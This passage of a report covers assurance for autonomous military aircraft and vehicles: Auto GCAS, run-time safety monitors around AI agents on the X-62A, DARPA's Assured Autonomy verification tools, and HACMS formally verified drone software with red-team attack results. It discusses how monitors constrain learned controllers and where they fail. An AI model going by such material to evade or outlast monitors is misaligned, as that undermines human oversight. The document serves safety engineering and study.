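An alarm set for the steepest of these dives would go off more than 1,000 meters too early in the shallowest, and one set for the shallowest would go off too late to help in the others. Auto GCAS avoids both problems by calculating the recovery for the aircraft's actual speed, attitude and surroundings.

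### Why pilots left it switched on

The Auto GCAS team ranked doing no harm first among its requirements, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. Fighter pilots have good reasons to fly low and dive steeply, and a system that acted early to prevent crashes could interrupt them. They had already switched off warning systems that did so. According to Hobbs and colleagues, this ranking was critical to the system's acceptance.

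In 1995, researchers studied what pilots would regard as interference. Pilots flew toward the ground at various speeds, dive angles and bank angles, and started an aggressive recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. After each run they rated the timing, their anxiety and how aggressive the maneuver had felt. The team used these results to set a limit based on "time available", the time left before a recovery would just scrape the ground. An automatic recovery that started with less than 1.5 seconds available did not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have acted.

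This 1.5-second nuisance limit is separate from the 1.5-second delay in the worked example. In the 30-degree dive, the last possible moment to act comes at 401 meters, and the aircraft reaches the nuisance limit 1.5 seconds earlier, at about 590 meters. Auto GCAS therefore has to act within a band of less than 200 meters, because the pilot may turn it off if it acts earlier and the aircraft will crash if it acts later.

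Errors in the data narrow the band. If the map and the navigation system could together be wrong by 50 meters, the monitor would have to act at least 50 meters higher to be safe, and would lose 0.4 of its 1.5 seconds. The designers therefore required terrain data accurate enough for recoveries that were both safe and nuisance-free.

False alarms were an even greater threat to acceptance. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary "fly-up" would probably make pilots turn the system off. Many of the requirements in Hobbs and colleagues' list specify when Auto GCAS must stay inactive, for example during landing, during aerial refueling or after a failure in equipment it depends on. A faulty navigation unit must not cause the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull toward the ground.

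Pilots can also interrupt a recovery, switch the system off or select a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. Hobbs and colleagues report that having an off switch increased trust, as did the choice of a maneuver that pilots learn to do themselves, a roll to wings level followed by a pull-up. A more elaborate recovery might have lost less height in some cases, but it would have been harder for pilots to predict and for engineers to verify.

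### AI agents on the X-62A

DARPA applied the idea of independent limits to machine learning in its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) program, which began in 2019 to develop trusted autonomy for air combat, according to DARPA (2023). In August 2020, ACE's AlphaDogfight Trials pitted AI agents against one another in simulated F-16s, and the winner then beat an experienced pilot in a simulator. Because the trials were simulated, they did not show whether an agent could safely fly a real jet.

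In December 2022, AFRL and DARPA flew their agents 12 times on a real jet, the Air Force Test Pilot School's X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate other aircraft. By September 2023 the ACE team had completed 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). That month an agent flew against a human pilot in another F-16. The two jets began with defensive maneuvers and worked up to nose-to-nose passes, coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, just over a second from a collision if that was their closing speed.

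The developers kept the agents within limits partly by building safety into their training, which consisted of billions of simulated maneuvers with rewards for good behavior. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reported that the early simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, and that the team added them before the flights. This makes the agents' early victories over human pilots in simulation less impressive, since a pilot in a real F-16 has to avoid overloading the airframe. Shield AI (2025), a contractor on the program, also describes "knock-it-off" criteria for stopping an engagement.

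Training does not guarantee safe behavior in flight, and the Pentagon acknowledged that the team was working "in advance of formal verification methods" for AI. A system of "safety trips" therefore protected the X-62A. According to The Air Current, the system was first proven in the late 1990s and did not change when the aircraft was upgraded for machine learning in 2022. It monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, the system disconnects the experimental controls, stabilizes the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The safety pilots could also disconnect the agent themselves.

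The X-62A had a run-time monitor, with a person as the final fallback. The technology was old and well tested, and ACE needed it. Kohler (2024) explained in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that machine learning had historically been off limits in flight-critical systems because of the high risk and the lack of independent control. The X-62A provided that control, so the team could try new agents quickly without first proving each one safe.

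Safety pilots did not use their switch during the dogfights, but Kohler does not report how often the automatic trips disconnected an agent. Without that count, the public results do not show whether the agents had learned to respect the limits or the aircraft was safe mainly because of the monitor. Breaking Defense (2024) reported DARPA's statement that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight, which supports the first explanation but does not include a count.

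The evidence about trust is also indirect. Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said the algorithms had to earn trust before real-world use, and officials pointed to the unused safety switch as a good sign. Neither Kohler nor DefenseScoop reports a trust score or ratings like those from 1995 for Auto GCAS. Such measurements may exist, because the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory supported the program. They would be useful to the Air Force because General Mark Kelly, a former head of its Air Combat Command, had warned that pilots would resist uncrewed partners they did not trust.

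Researchers have also designed monitors for learned controllers. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyzes the hazards of a hypothetical flight test in which a neural network steers an aircraft back into formation while a monitor prevents collisions and keeps it inside a permitted area. The testers would check the monitor with a scripted controller as well as with the neural network, because they can program a script to approach a limit deliberately.

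In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), researchers put such a monitor around a neural network in a simulated X-62A. They sent the aircraft toward another one and relied on the monitor to evade it. This type of monitor can adjust the network's commands instead of replacing them, so it intervenes more smoothly. The researchers had designed it with a simpler model of flight and used the simulation to test whether it would still work on a more realistic one. DARPA's Assured Autonomy program built other monitors for taxiing aircraft and ground vehicles.

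### From test aircraft to uncrewed combat aircraft

Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said ACE's successes contributed to his decision to go ahead with Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force expected to field more than a thousand of them.

The flight tests have since become more realistic. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the X-62A did not use real-world sensors. That changed in 2026, when an agent used data from an infrared sensor pod to intercept a live T-38 jet. It flew 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin (2026). Real sensors can be wrong, so a monitor that relies on them to avoid other aircraft needs larger buffers than one with perfect information.

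DARPA has also moved beyond this single research aircraft. *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification* (D'Urso, 2026) reports flights of an F-16 with a new autonomy kit, under a DARPA program that follows ACE. A person supervises the software in these tests. Test pilots on the X-62A can still disengage the agent, according to The Aviationist (2026).

An uncrewed jet needs an automatic fallback more than the X-62A does, because it has nobody on board to take over and its radio link to a human supervisor may fail in combat. A jet can't stop the way a ground vehicle can, so Hobbs and colleagues suggest circling in a known safe area. However, a circling jet would be an easy target over enemy territory.

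The Aviationist describes several simple modes on the YFQ-44A, one of the new uncrewed jets, including patrols along preset waypoints and an automatic return to base. These modes could serve as fallbacks, but their existence doesn't show that a monitor switches to them when the autonomy software nears a limit. It is therefore unclear whether run-time monitors like Auto GCAS have reached the *fielded* level on these aircraft.

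### Errors that a monitor cannot catch

Even for flight safety, monitors become harder to design as the number of limits grows. A jet may have to avoid a hill, another aircraft and the edge of a test range at the same time, and separate monitors could order incompatible maneuvers. One solution is to combine them. The Air Force and Lockheed Martin have combined Auto GCAS with a system that chooses among nine maneuvers to avoid other aircraft, so that the jet does not hit the ground while avoiding a collision in the air. Hobbs and colleagues warn that such integration greatly increases cost and development time. The alternative is to keep the monitors separate and respond to the most urgent danger first. Each monitor is then easier to verify, but the jet might leave the test range to avoid the hill.

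*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that existing monitors deal mainly with the vehicle's own safety, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road, rather than with mistakes about the mission. Its monitor checks whether a command would still let the vehicle reach its checkpoints, avoid restricted areas and stay within its budget. These goals are broader, but software can still express each one as a condition to check.

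A monitor for target identification would be much harder to build. Auto GCAS can compare a predicted path with a terrain map, but if an uncrewed jet's software mistook a bus for a missile launcher, there would be no equivalent map of hostile vehicles to check against. The monitor would have to identify the vehicle independently, and if engineers had a simple, verified way to do that, they would not need the learned model. A second learned model could check the first, but it might make the same mistake, and engineers could not verify it as thoroughly as they can verify an automatic pull-up.

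Choosing a fallback is also a problem. Holding fire would protect the vehicle if it is a bus, but may let it kill friendly troops if it is a launcher about to fire on them. Handing the decision to a person helps only if there is enough time and the person has better information than the software.

A monitor can still enforce some rules about weapons. The ACE team trained and tested its agents to respect weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire, which depend largely on position and direction. Software could block a shot outside a permitted zone, much as Auto GCAS prevents a crash, but it could not determine whether a vehicle inside the zone was the right target.

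## The Assured Autonomy program and its tools for vehicles that learn

In August 2017 DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, a program on learning-enabled components, the parts of a system whose behavior comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules. It combined methods for checking a neural network before deployment with run-time monitors, which let a vehicle use a network that engineers can't fully check. The researchers tried their tools on an aircraft, a ground vehicle and an undersea vehicle. They released much of the software and helped build a research community that is still active. However, the program's published accounts contain no example of a weapon program that adopted one of the tools.

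### Why DARPA did not want to rely on testing

In *Assured Autonomy* (Neema, 2017), a briefing for bidders, program manager Sandeep Neema cited a RAND Corporation estimate that establishing a self-driving car's safety by traditional testing would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion.

The numbers are so large because serious failures are rare. Suppose human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A driverless car with the same crash rate would have about a 5 percent chance of covering 300 million miles without one. Testers would therefore need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to be 95 percent confident the car was safer than a human driver. If the developer then retrained the car's neural network, they could not assume the old miles still counted. Simulated miles are cheaper, but DARPA (2017) thought simulation gave very little confidence about rare, disastrous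 events.

Existing certification rules did not help much either. DARPA noted that they assume a system stops learning once it is deployed. They fit poorly even with networks that do stop. Darren Cofer of the avionics company Collins Aerospace explained why in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020), using the civil standard for flight software, DO-178C. Developers have to show that their software does what its requirements call for and nothing else. They normally do this by tracing each piece of code to a requirement and checking that their tests have run all of it. But a few images can run all the code in a neural network, and nobody can trace one of its millions of learned numbers to a requirement.

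DARPA's answer was "continual assurance". *Assured Autonomy* describes engineers provisionally establishing at design time that a system is safe and works correctly, then monitoring, updating and evaluating that judgment in operation as the system and its surroundings change. For example, the claim that an aircraft will stay on the runway may depend on evidence that its camera works well in daylight. If a monitor detects that the images have become too dark, that evidence no longer supports the claim, and the aircraft should slow down or stop. Neema called this "conditional evidence" and wanted software to reassess the whole safety argument during operation.

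He also gave bidders illustrative targets:

| Measure | In 2017 | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variables in a system that tools can verify | 10 or more | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| Learned components in that system | None | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |
| Computing load added by monitors | Not applicable | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Pieces of conditional evidence | Not applicable | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
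| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | A tenth as many | A hundredth | A thousandth |

The last target would have reduced the number of trials to between 10 and 100. That would have been very valuable to a program office, but bidders could propose their own measures, and DARPA's public report on the first phase contains no scores.

DARPA spent about as much on Assured Autonomy as on Explainable AI. *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (DARPA, 2019) lists $15.7 million for fiscal 2018, $17.5 million for fiscal 2019 and a request of $25.6 million for fiscal 2020. All of it was for applied research, so a military service that wanted a finished product would have had to pay for several more stages of development.

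### Boeing's taxiing aircraft

The first phase lasted 18 months and ended with demonstrations on three kinds of vehicle, which DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes. Boeing provided an experimental system that steers an aircraft on the ground, which uncrewed aircraft need to do at airfields and on carrier decks. UC Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and the company SGT supplied the assurance tools.

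In Boeing's system, TaxiNet, a neural network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the runway's centerline and the angle between its heading and that line. A hand-written controller uses these estimates to steer. Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 1.5 meters of the centerline.

Berkeley's tool, VerifAI, searches for conditions in which such a system fails. *VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) presented it as a general toolkit for systems with learned parts. An engineer describes a range of situations in a small programming language, and VerifAI picks specific cases, runs them in a simulator and scores how close each came to breaking the requirement. It can use those scores to choose the next cases, which makes rare failures easier to find.

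*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) applied it to TaxiNet. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley team which images it had used for training, so the team could not predict gaps in the training data. They varied the time of day, the clouds, the rain, and the aircraft's starting position and angle. Some runs began as much as 8 meters off the centerline, so the aircraft had 10 seconds to get within 1.5 meters of it and then had to stay there until the 30-second run ended.

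In more than 4,000 simulated runs, the original system met this requirement only 55 percent of the time. VerifAI's records helped the team find out why:

- The network did badly in the dim light of early morning.
- It steered the aircraft off the runway near an intersection, where the markings disappeared.
- On clear afternoons it was confused by the aircraft's own shadow. When the team turned off shadows in the simulator, the erratic afternoon results went away.

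The team also reran failed cases with the aircraft's true position in place of the network's estimate. The controller then met the requirement every time, so the network was at fault. Finally, they retrained it on simulated images from a wider range of conditions, without using more images than before:

| Version of TaxiNet | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
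| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Retrained on randomly chosen conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
| Retrained on evenly spread conditions | 83% | 0.6% |

This is more useful than a list of failures, because the engineers found the causes and removed several of them. But the best of these versions still failed 17 percent of the time and couldn't handle the intersection. The case study also wasn't a hard test of VerifAI's ability to find rare failures, since random sampling was enough to find failures in a system that failed in nearly half its runs. VerifAI uses mathematically precise requirements, but it does not prove that a system is safe, because a failure may occur in a case it hasn't tried.

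For protection during operation, the researchers added a run-time monitor that DARPA called an "eyes-closed" safety kernel. They tested it in simulation and on a small aircraft. When an obstacle appeared in the aircraft's path, the kernel steered the aircraft around it. When the researchers obscured the camera or added noise to its images, the aircraft stopped until it could safely continue. DARPA did not report how many live trials the team ran or how often the kernel missed an obstacle.

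Cofer described the monitors that Collins built for the same problem. One estimated the aircraft's position from GPS, another used conventional image processing to find the centerline, and a third relied on inertial sensors. The software used whichever estimate was most reliable at the time and chose among three commands: normal, slow and halt. Slowing shortened the stopping distance and gave the network time to recover, so the aircraft didn't have to stop on the runway after every doubtful image. Another monitor checked whether the images still resembled the training data.

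Collins tested the design with a deliberately bad network. The company trained it only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and the monitor intervened to keep the aircraft safe. This was a fair test of the monitor, although the engineers knew in advance what kind of failure to expect. Cofer asked whether engineers could always build a monitor and a fallback that were simpler to verify than the network. For taxiing they could, because GPS provides a rough independent check on position.

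### The Army's off-road vehicle

HRL Laboratories, a research company owned by Boeing and General Motors, worked with the Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center on a self-driving MRZR, a light off-road military vehicle made by Polaris. HRL relied more on proof than Berkeley did. In *The ExACT Tools for Safe Autonomy* (2018), HRL said it would combine a precise description of the driving software with a model of the vehicle's physics, then prove that the vehicle could not break its safety rules if it behaved as the model predicted.

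A hypothetical stopping problem shows how such a proof depends on its assumptions. A vehicle that brakes as hard as the ground allows needs this distance to stop:

d = v² / (2μg)

A braking vehicle on level ground stops in a distance of about v²/(2μg), where v is its speed, μ is the coefficient of friction between tires and ground, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 10 meters per second, it needs 7.3 meters on dry dirt (μ = 0.7) but 17 meters on mud (μ = 0.3). A proof that it will stop within 10 meters must therefore assume that μ is at least 0.51. HRL's run-time monitor was meant to track such assumptions, so that the vehicle would not keep relying on the proof after driving into mud.

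HRL first used its tools to find situations in which a learned component might behave unexpectedly, and confirmed in simulation that they led to unsafe behavior. The physical test used lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and produces a cloud of points. HRL's learned software labeled each point as ground or not ground, and the vehicle treated the points above the ground as obstacles. DARPA reported that the MRZR followed a planned path around obstacles and that the verified method performed significantly better than a baseline.

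DARPA did not give the size of the improvement or state which properties HRL had proved. The properties matter because a proof may cover how the software calculates but not whether its results are correct. For example, HRL might prove that a small measurement error can't change a point's label, but the software could still consistently label a flat rock as ground.

### Northrop Grumman's undersea vehicle

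Northrop Grumman worked with Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania on an uncrewed undersea vehicle that had to inspect a structure on the seafloor without a map of the area. Radio and GPS don't work well underwater, so an operator can't easily step in if the software makes a mistake.

Vanderbilt's main contribution was the ALC toolchain, named after its project, Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-physical systems. In *Assessing Robustness and Resilience of AI* (Karsai), project leader Gabor Karsai described how an engineer would use it to draw the vehicle's design, collect simulated data, train a network, test it and build the written safety argument. The toolchain records which data produced which network and links test results to the claims they support. If someone retrains a network, the engineer can see which evidence is out of date.

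The toolchain also trains a monitor to recognize unfamiliar input. The monitor scores how unusual each new image is and compares this score with those of images set aside during training. If only 4 of 1,000 such images are at least as unusual as the new one, the new image has a "p-value" of 0.004. With an alarm threshold of 0.01, the monitor would flag it.

With that threshold, about 1 percent of ordinary images will set off the alarm. A camera that takes ten images a second would cause a false alarm roughly every ten seconds. Vanderbilt therefore developed a test that looks at the whole sequence and raises an alarm when low p-values keep appearing. In a driving simulation, the researchers trained a network in light rain and used such a test to detect when the rain became heavier than anything in the training data. An alarm means only that conditions are unfamiliar, and the network may still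 be giving correct answers.

DARPA reported that the undersea vehicle found its way safely with only basic instructions, took much less time and energy than before, and combined several missions into one. Most of these are gains in capability, which suggest why a navy might want the learned component but don't show how much evidence the assurance tools provided that it was safe. DARPA doesn't state whether the test was in water. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* describes the university's own demonstration platform as a small robot, on wheels or something similar, that moved like an undersea vehicle.

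Neema said after these tests that the tools still needed important work before they would be eligible for deployment.

### How to bound a network's outputs

VerifAI checks individual cases, but other teams wanted to prove that a network behaves correctly for every input within a range. One way is to calculate, layer by layer, the range of values the network can produce from those inputs.

Consider a tiny hypothetical network that steers a taxiing aircraft. Its two inputs are d, the distance to the right of the centerline in meters, and h, the angle to the right in degrees. Its output, y, is how many degrees to steer left. The network has two hidden neurons:

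a = max(0, 2d + h)

b = max(0, d + h − 2)

y = a − 2b

The "max" means that a neuron outputs zero whenever its sum is negative. Engineers want to prove that the aircraft will always steer left when it is 1 to 2 meters right of the centerline and pointing within 1 degree of straight ahead. This means proving that y is above 0 whenever d is between 1 and 2 and h is between −1 and 1.

1. **Bound the sums.** The smallest possible value of 2d + h is 2 × 1 − 1 = 1, and the largest is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. In the same way, d + h − 2 lies between −2 and 1.
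2. **Apply the max.** This leaves a between 1 and 5. The negative values of the second sum become zero, so b is between 0 and 1.
3. **Bound the output.** The smallest value of a − 2b is 1 − 2 × 1 = −1, and the largest is 5 − 0 = 5.

A lower bound above 0 would have completed the proof, but a bound of −1 doesn't mean the aircraft will ever steer right. The calculation combined the smallest a (when d is 1 and h is −1) with the largest b (when d is 2 and h is 1), and the aircraft can't be in both positions at once.

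To get a tighter answer, the engineers can consider separately the cases in which the second neuron is off and on:

- **Off:** b is 0, so y = 2d + h, which is at least 1.
- **On:** b = d + h − 2, so y = 2d + h − 2(d + h − 2) = 4 − h, which is at least 3.

The aircraft therefore always steers left by at least 1 degree. This short calculation covers infinitely many positions, which no number of test runs could do.

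Checking separate cases can take a lot of computation. The first neuron didn't need separate cases, because its sum was positive over the whole range, but each neuron that might be either off or on can double the number of combinations. With 10 such neurons there may be 1,024 combinations, with 30 more than a billion, and with 300 more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Practical tools rule out many combinations early or use looser bounds, which are quicker to calculate but may leave the engineer without a proof or a real failure, as in step 3.

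A narrow range of inputs makes the problem easier because fewer neurons can switch. This helps explain a result Karsai reported for Vanderbilt's software, which checked VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million learned numbers, in 574 seconds on one processor core. The project's goal was 60 minutes. The software needed only eight pieces to describe the possible outputs.

But the check covered only one image and one pattern of noise, applied at no more than 0.000002% of its full strength. Even if the full pattern could turn a black pixel white, the largest change allowed would be about five millionths of one step on the usual 256-step brightness scale. The result shows that the software can process a large network, but it is little evidence that the network would resist a realistic attack.

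Vision networks pose another problem, which faster computers won't solve. An engineer can specify a range of distances and angles, but nobody can describe every possible photograph of a runway as a range of pixel values. Without such a description, no proof can cover every image. VerifAI avoids this difficulty by varying the weather and the time of day instead of pixels, but it only tests separate cases.

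### Collision avoidance in the later phases

In the second phase, Boeing and Collins moved on to avoiding another aircraft in flight, a problem with fewer and simpler inputs. Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary (2023) describe Boeing's learned route planner in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction*. Its network has 8 inputs, such as the other aircraft's speed and distance, and 512 hidden neurons. They trained it on the equivalent of three years of simulated flight. They limited the simulated aircraft to gentler turns than the real one could make, so that the real one could follow the planned route.

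In over 10,000 random simulated encounters, the planner avoided the other aircraft and returned to its route 98 percent of the time. In most of the failures, the two aircraft started so close together that a conflict was probably inevitable. The simplified test included only one other aircraft, which never reacted, and gave the planner perfect information about its position. Osipychev and colleagues concluded that the planner could not work without a monitor.

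Boeing demonstrated the system on a Cessna Caravan in Washington State in 2021. Collins supplied a monitor that predicted the paths of both aircraft and could replace the network's plan with one from a conventional backup planner, according to *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023). As in the taxiing tests, the researchers included a deliberately defective network.

Because the network had so few inputs, Collins could also analyze it mathematically. Its engineers used Marabou, a verification tool that splits a problem into cases, much as in the steering example. They confirmed that when the two aircraft were flying in the same direction less than 2,750 meters apart, Boeing's aircraft would always turn away. But they found that it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. This showed the engineers when the monitor would have to step in.

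Cofer concluded that developers of a network with a few well-defined numerical inputs might be able to provide enough evidence to certify it for even the most safety-critical uses, but that developers of a complex vision network could not yet do so. By that standard, Boeing's collision planner was closer to certification than TaxiNet, the network the program had started with.

DARPA's original schedule ended with a final demonstration in early 2022. No final report comparing the results with the 2017 targets appears to be public.

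### A lasting research community

The abstract of *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)*, a DARPA briefing, lists two routes for releasing the program's tools. One was CPS-VO, an online platform for researchers who study computer-controlled physical systems. The other was the JAIC, CDAO's predecessor, and was marked "planned".

Good evidence supports the first route. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal presents the program's work to commercial and defense developers. CPS-VO's *ALC Toolchain* page lets registered users launch Vanderbilt's software, and Karsai's slides link to public code for the verification tools. These tools clearly reached the *released* level.

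DARPA's briefing also lists a neural-network verification competition among the program's results. In this annual event, VNN-COMP, research teams run their tools on the same networks and try to prove or disprove the same properties within a time limit. The problems include networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, according to *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, by Genin, Papusha and colleagues. Collins contributed a network that predicts how long equipment will last. The competition gives researchers a reason to keep improving their tools without a DARPA contract, and shows engineers which tools work best on a given type of network. But a high score on a small benchmark doesn't mean a tool can handle a complete weapon system.

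TaxiNet has also become a standard research problem. More than eight years after the program began, *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simplified version of TaxiNet to test software that blocks unsafe steering commands.

Pentagon researchers and testers knew of this work. Kerianne Hobbs of the Air Force Research Laboratory, lead author of the 2021 review of run-time monitors, worked with Vanderbilt researchers on *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues). The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, published a web page about the program, *Assured Autonomy* (2022), which describes DARPA's goals but not a test in which the office used the tools.

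### Little sign of adoption

It is unclear whether the planned release through the JAIC took place. None of the 11 tools that CDAO listed for its JATIC test suite in 2024 came from Assured Autonomy. One reason may be that JATIC tests vision models on their own, while most of the Assured Autonomy tools deal with a vehicle's controls or its complete design.

DARPA raised the value of Vanderbilt's contract from $7.2 million to $9.9 million and moved its end date from April 2022 to August 2024, according to HigherGov's *FA875018C0089*. About $1 million came from pandemic relief laws, so the extension may partly reflect delays. The contract paid for research and development, and the record lists no office that took over the software afterward, so the toolchain doesn't meet the definition of *maintained*.

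The partners had good opportunities to go further. The Army had the MRZR, Northrop Grumman had the undersea vehicle, and DARPA had mentioned carrier decks as a use for automatic taxiing. In their accounts of the program, DARPA, Vanderbilt and Collins do not report that any of these partners used a tool on a program of record. This is only weak evidence that none did, because a contractor can use a design tool internally without announcing it.

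Boeing is still working on automatic taxiing. In early 2025 its engineers tested a system on a Cessna Caravan at a NASA site in California, as a step toward use on commercial jets, according to Boeing (2025). The system combines digital instructions from air traffic control with data from the aircraft's sensors. Boeing's account does not mention TaxiNet, VerifAI or DARPA, so it does not show that Boeing kept the assurance tools.

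Collins Aerospace provides the best evidence that the program's methods spread into industry. In April 2023 it completed a report with Europe's aviation safety regulator on how mathematical verification could help certify machine learning, using the equipment-life network as an example. Cofer's list of recommended methods included Marabou, run-time monitors and Vanderbilt's verification software. If regulators accept evidence from these methods, aircraft makers could have a commercial reason to maintain the tools. Military programs might benefit too, since Collins says they often refer to civil certification rules. But in 2023 the regulator's guidance was still a draft for comment, and an industry standard was in preparation.

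Cofer's next steps also included a new DARPA program, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR). In its 2022 call for proposals, DARPA sought systems that combine machine learning with explicit logical rules, which should make them easier to verify. Neema had already left DARPA or was about to. By March 2023 he was a professor at Vanderbilt, according to the National Academies' *Agenda* (2023) for a meeting where he briefed a committee on Assured Autonomy.

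## Mathematically verified software from the HACMS drone program

Engineers can prove far more about hand-written code than about a neural network. In the High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program, which ran from 2012 to 2017, DARPA paid researchers to use mathematical proofs to protect uncrewed vehicles from hackers. After the researchers rebuilt the software of a small drone and a Boeing helicopter, professional hackers who had previously taken over both aircraft could no longer do so. The most important component, an operating-system kernel called seL4, has been free to download since 2014. Yet in May 2026 the Pentagon was still drafting a strategy for getting tools like these into its weapons.

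HACMS produced assurance for the same kinds of vehicle as the AI programs, though it did not study AI itself. Its tools have had more time to spread than those of XAI, GARD or Assured Autonomy.

### Breaking into the original aircraft

The program used formal methods, in which an engineer states precisely what software must do and builds a mathematical proof that the code does it. A computer then checks each step of the proof.

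Before anyone improved the vehicles, DARPA had a red team led by Draper Laboratory, a nonprofit engineering company, attack them. *The HACMS program* (2017), by Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, who managed HACMS for DARPA, reports that the attackers had six weeks, all the source code and all the documentation. The program concentrated on remote attacks because an enemy could use them against many vehicles at once.

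The red team found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle. The team connected to the quadcopter in flight, ordered it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. This was not very surprising, because the quadcopter was a hobbyist's machine. Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots, should have been a harder target. According to DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* (2025), Boeing's engineers were confident it was immune to such attacks. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, a paper by the developers of seL4, reports that in 2013 the red team gained enough control to crash the helicopter or send it anywhere.

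The helicopter's mission computer ran a single large application on Linux, so an attacker who got into any part of the application could reach the rest. This computer handled the radio link and the camera, and passed orders to a second computer that flew the aircraft.

### How seL4 contains an attack

A kernel is the core of an operating system and controls access to memory and devices. The seL4 kernel has only about 10,000 lines of code and leaves most other jobs, such as running a camera, to separate components. A component needs a "capability" to change a piece of memory or send a message. Each capability specifies an object and the actions permitted on it.

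The kernel's developers describe a simplified version of the quadcopter's mission computer. Its security depends mainly on three components:

| Component | Its job | Worst result if an attacker controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Linux, with the camera and Wi-Fi | Sends image data to the encryption component | False image data |
| Radio link | Carries encrypted messages to and from the ground | Lost or altered messages; the encryption component rejects altered ones |
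| Encryption component | Checks commands and forwards them to the flight computer | Any command can reach the flight computer |

Engineers can therefore leave a vulnerable Linux system in place and concentrate on the small encryption component. But this works only if the kernel itself has no bug that lets one component interfere with another. The developers ruled out such bugs by proving that everything the software can do also appears in a mathematical specification:

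behaviors of the machine code ⊆ behaviors of the C code ⊆ behaviors in the specification

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. The developers then proved that the specification never lets a component change data without permission, so the machine code never does either. They also proved that no component can gain more authority than the system's access policy allows, or read another component's data without permission.

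A correct kernel offers little protection if its settings are wrong, and a system of this size needs tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities. A second tool, CAmkES, generates the settings from an engineer's description of the components and their connections. It also generates the code that carries messages between components, and proofs that the results match the description.

These proofs left several gaps:

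- **Generated code.** By 2018 the developers had demonstrated the whole process for only one type of connection between components.
- **Startup.** They had verified a model of the program that sets up the components, but not its actual code. The kernel's own startup was also unverified, according to Formal Methods at Scale's *Making the Software TCB Trustworthy* (2019).
- **Hardware.** The proofs assume that the processor works correctly, and they simplify its memory hardware.
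- **Timing.** A component might still leak information through how long its operations take.
- **Other software.** The researchers wrote much of the new code in Ivory, a language that prevents memory errors but doesn't ensure that a program does the right thing.

The final step, from the kernel's guarantees to the security of the whole helicopter, remained an informal argument.

### The attacks on the rebuilt aircraft

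After 16 months the researchers gave the red team a quadcopter with about 80,000 lines of new high-assurance code. It did not yet run seL4, and it lacked some of the original's functions, including about a fifth of its GPS navigation. The red team again had six weeks and the full source code but could not break in.

In the second phase, the researchers put seL4 on the mission computers of both aircraft. The red team failed to break in remotely. DARPA also gave the team full administrator control of the Linux component, as if an earlier attack had succeeded. In six weeks the team could not break out of that component or disrupt either aircraft. When it attacked the quadcopter in flight from inside the component, it destroyed the camera application, but the flight controls kept working.

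In February 2017 the Little Bird flew itself around hills near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board. During the flight, rogue camera software and a virus from a USB stick attacked the mission computer. They compromised some subsystems, but the pilot never had to touch the controls.

Six weeks without a successful attack is stronger evidence of security here than it would normally be, because the attackers knew the whole design, began one test inside the system, and faced a kernel with a proof of why they could not get out. Without those conditions, the result would be weak evidence, since a better team with more time might succeed. The trials also showed that the method did not depend on academics rewriting everything, since Boeing's own engineers did most of the work on the helicopter. The safety pilot noticed no difference in handling, although Fisher and colleagues report that a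 standard message through seL4 took 227 processor cycles, about 10 percent more than the 206 of a comparable unverified kernel.

### The vulnerabilities that remained

In 2025 DARPA wrote that nobody had yet hacked the system, and that hackers at the DEF CON security conference had also failed to hack the quadcopter. The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The FRACTURE Project* (2017), is more cautious. It credits the researchers with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but adds that vulnerabilities remained when the program ended.

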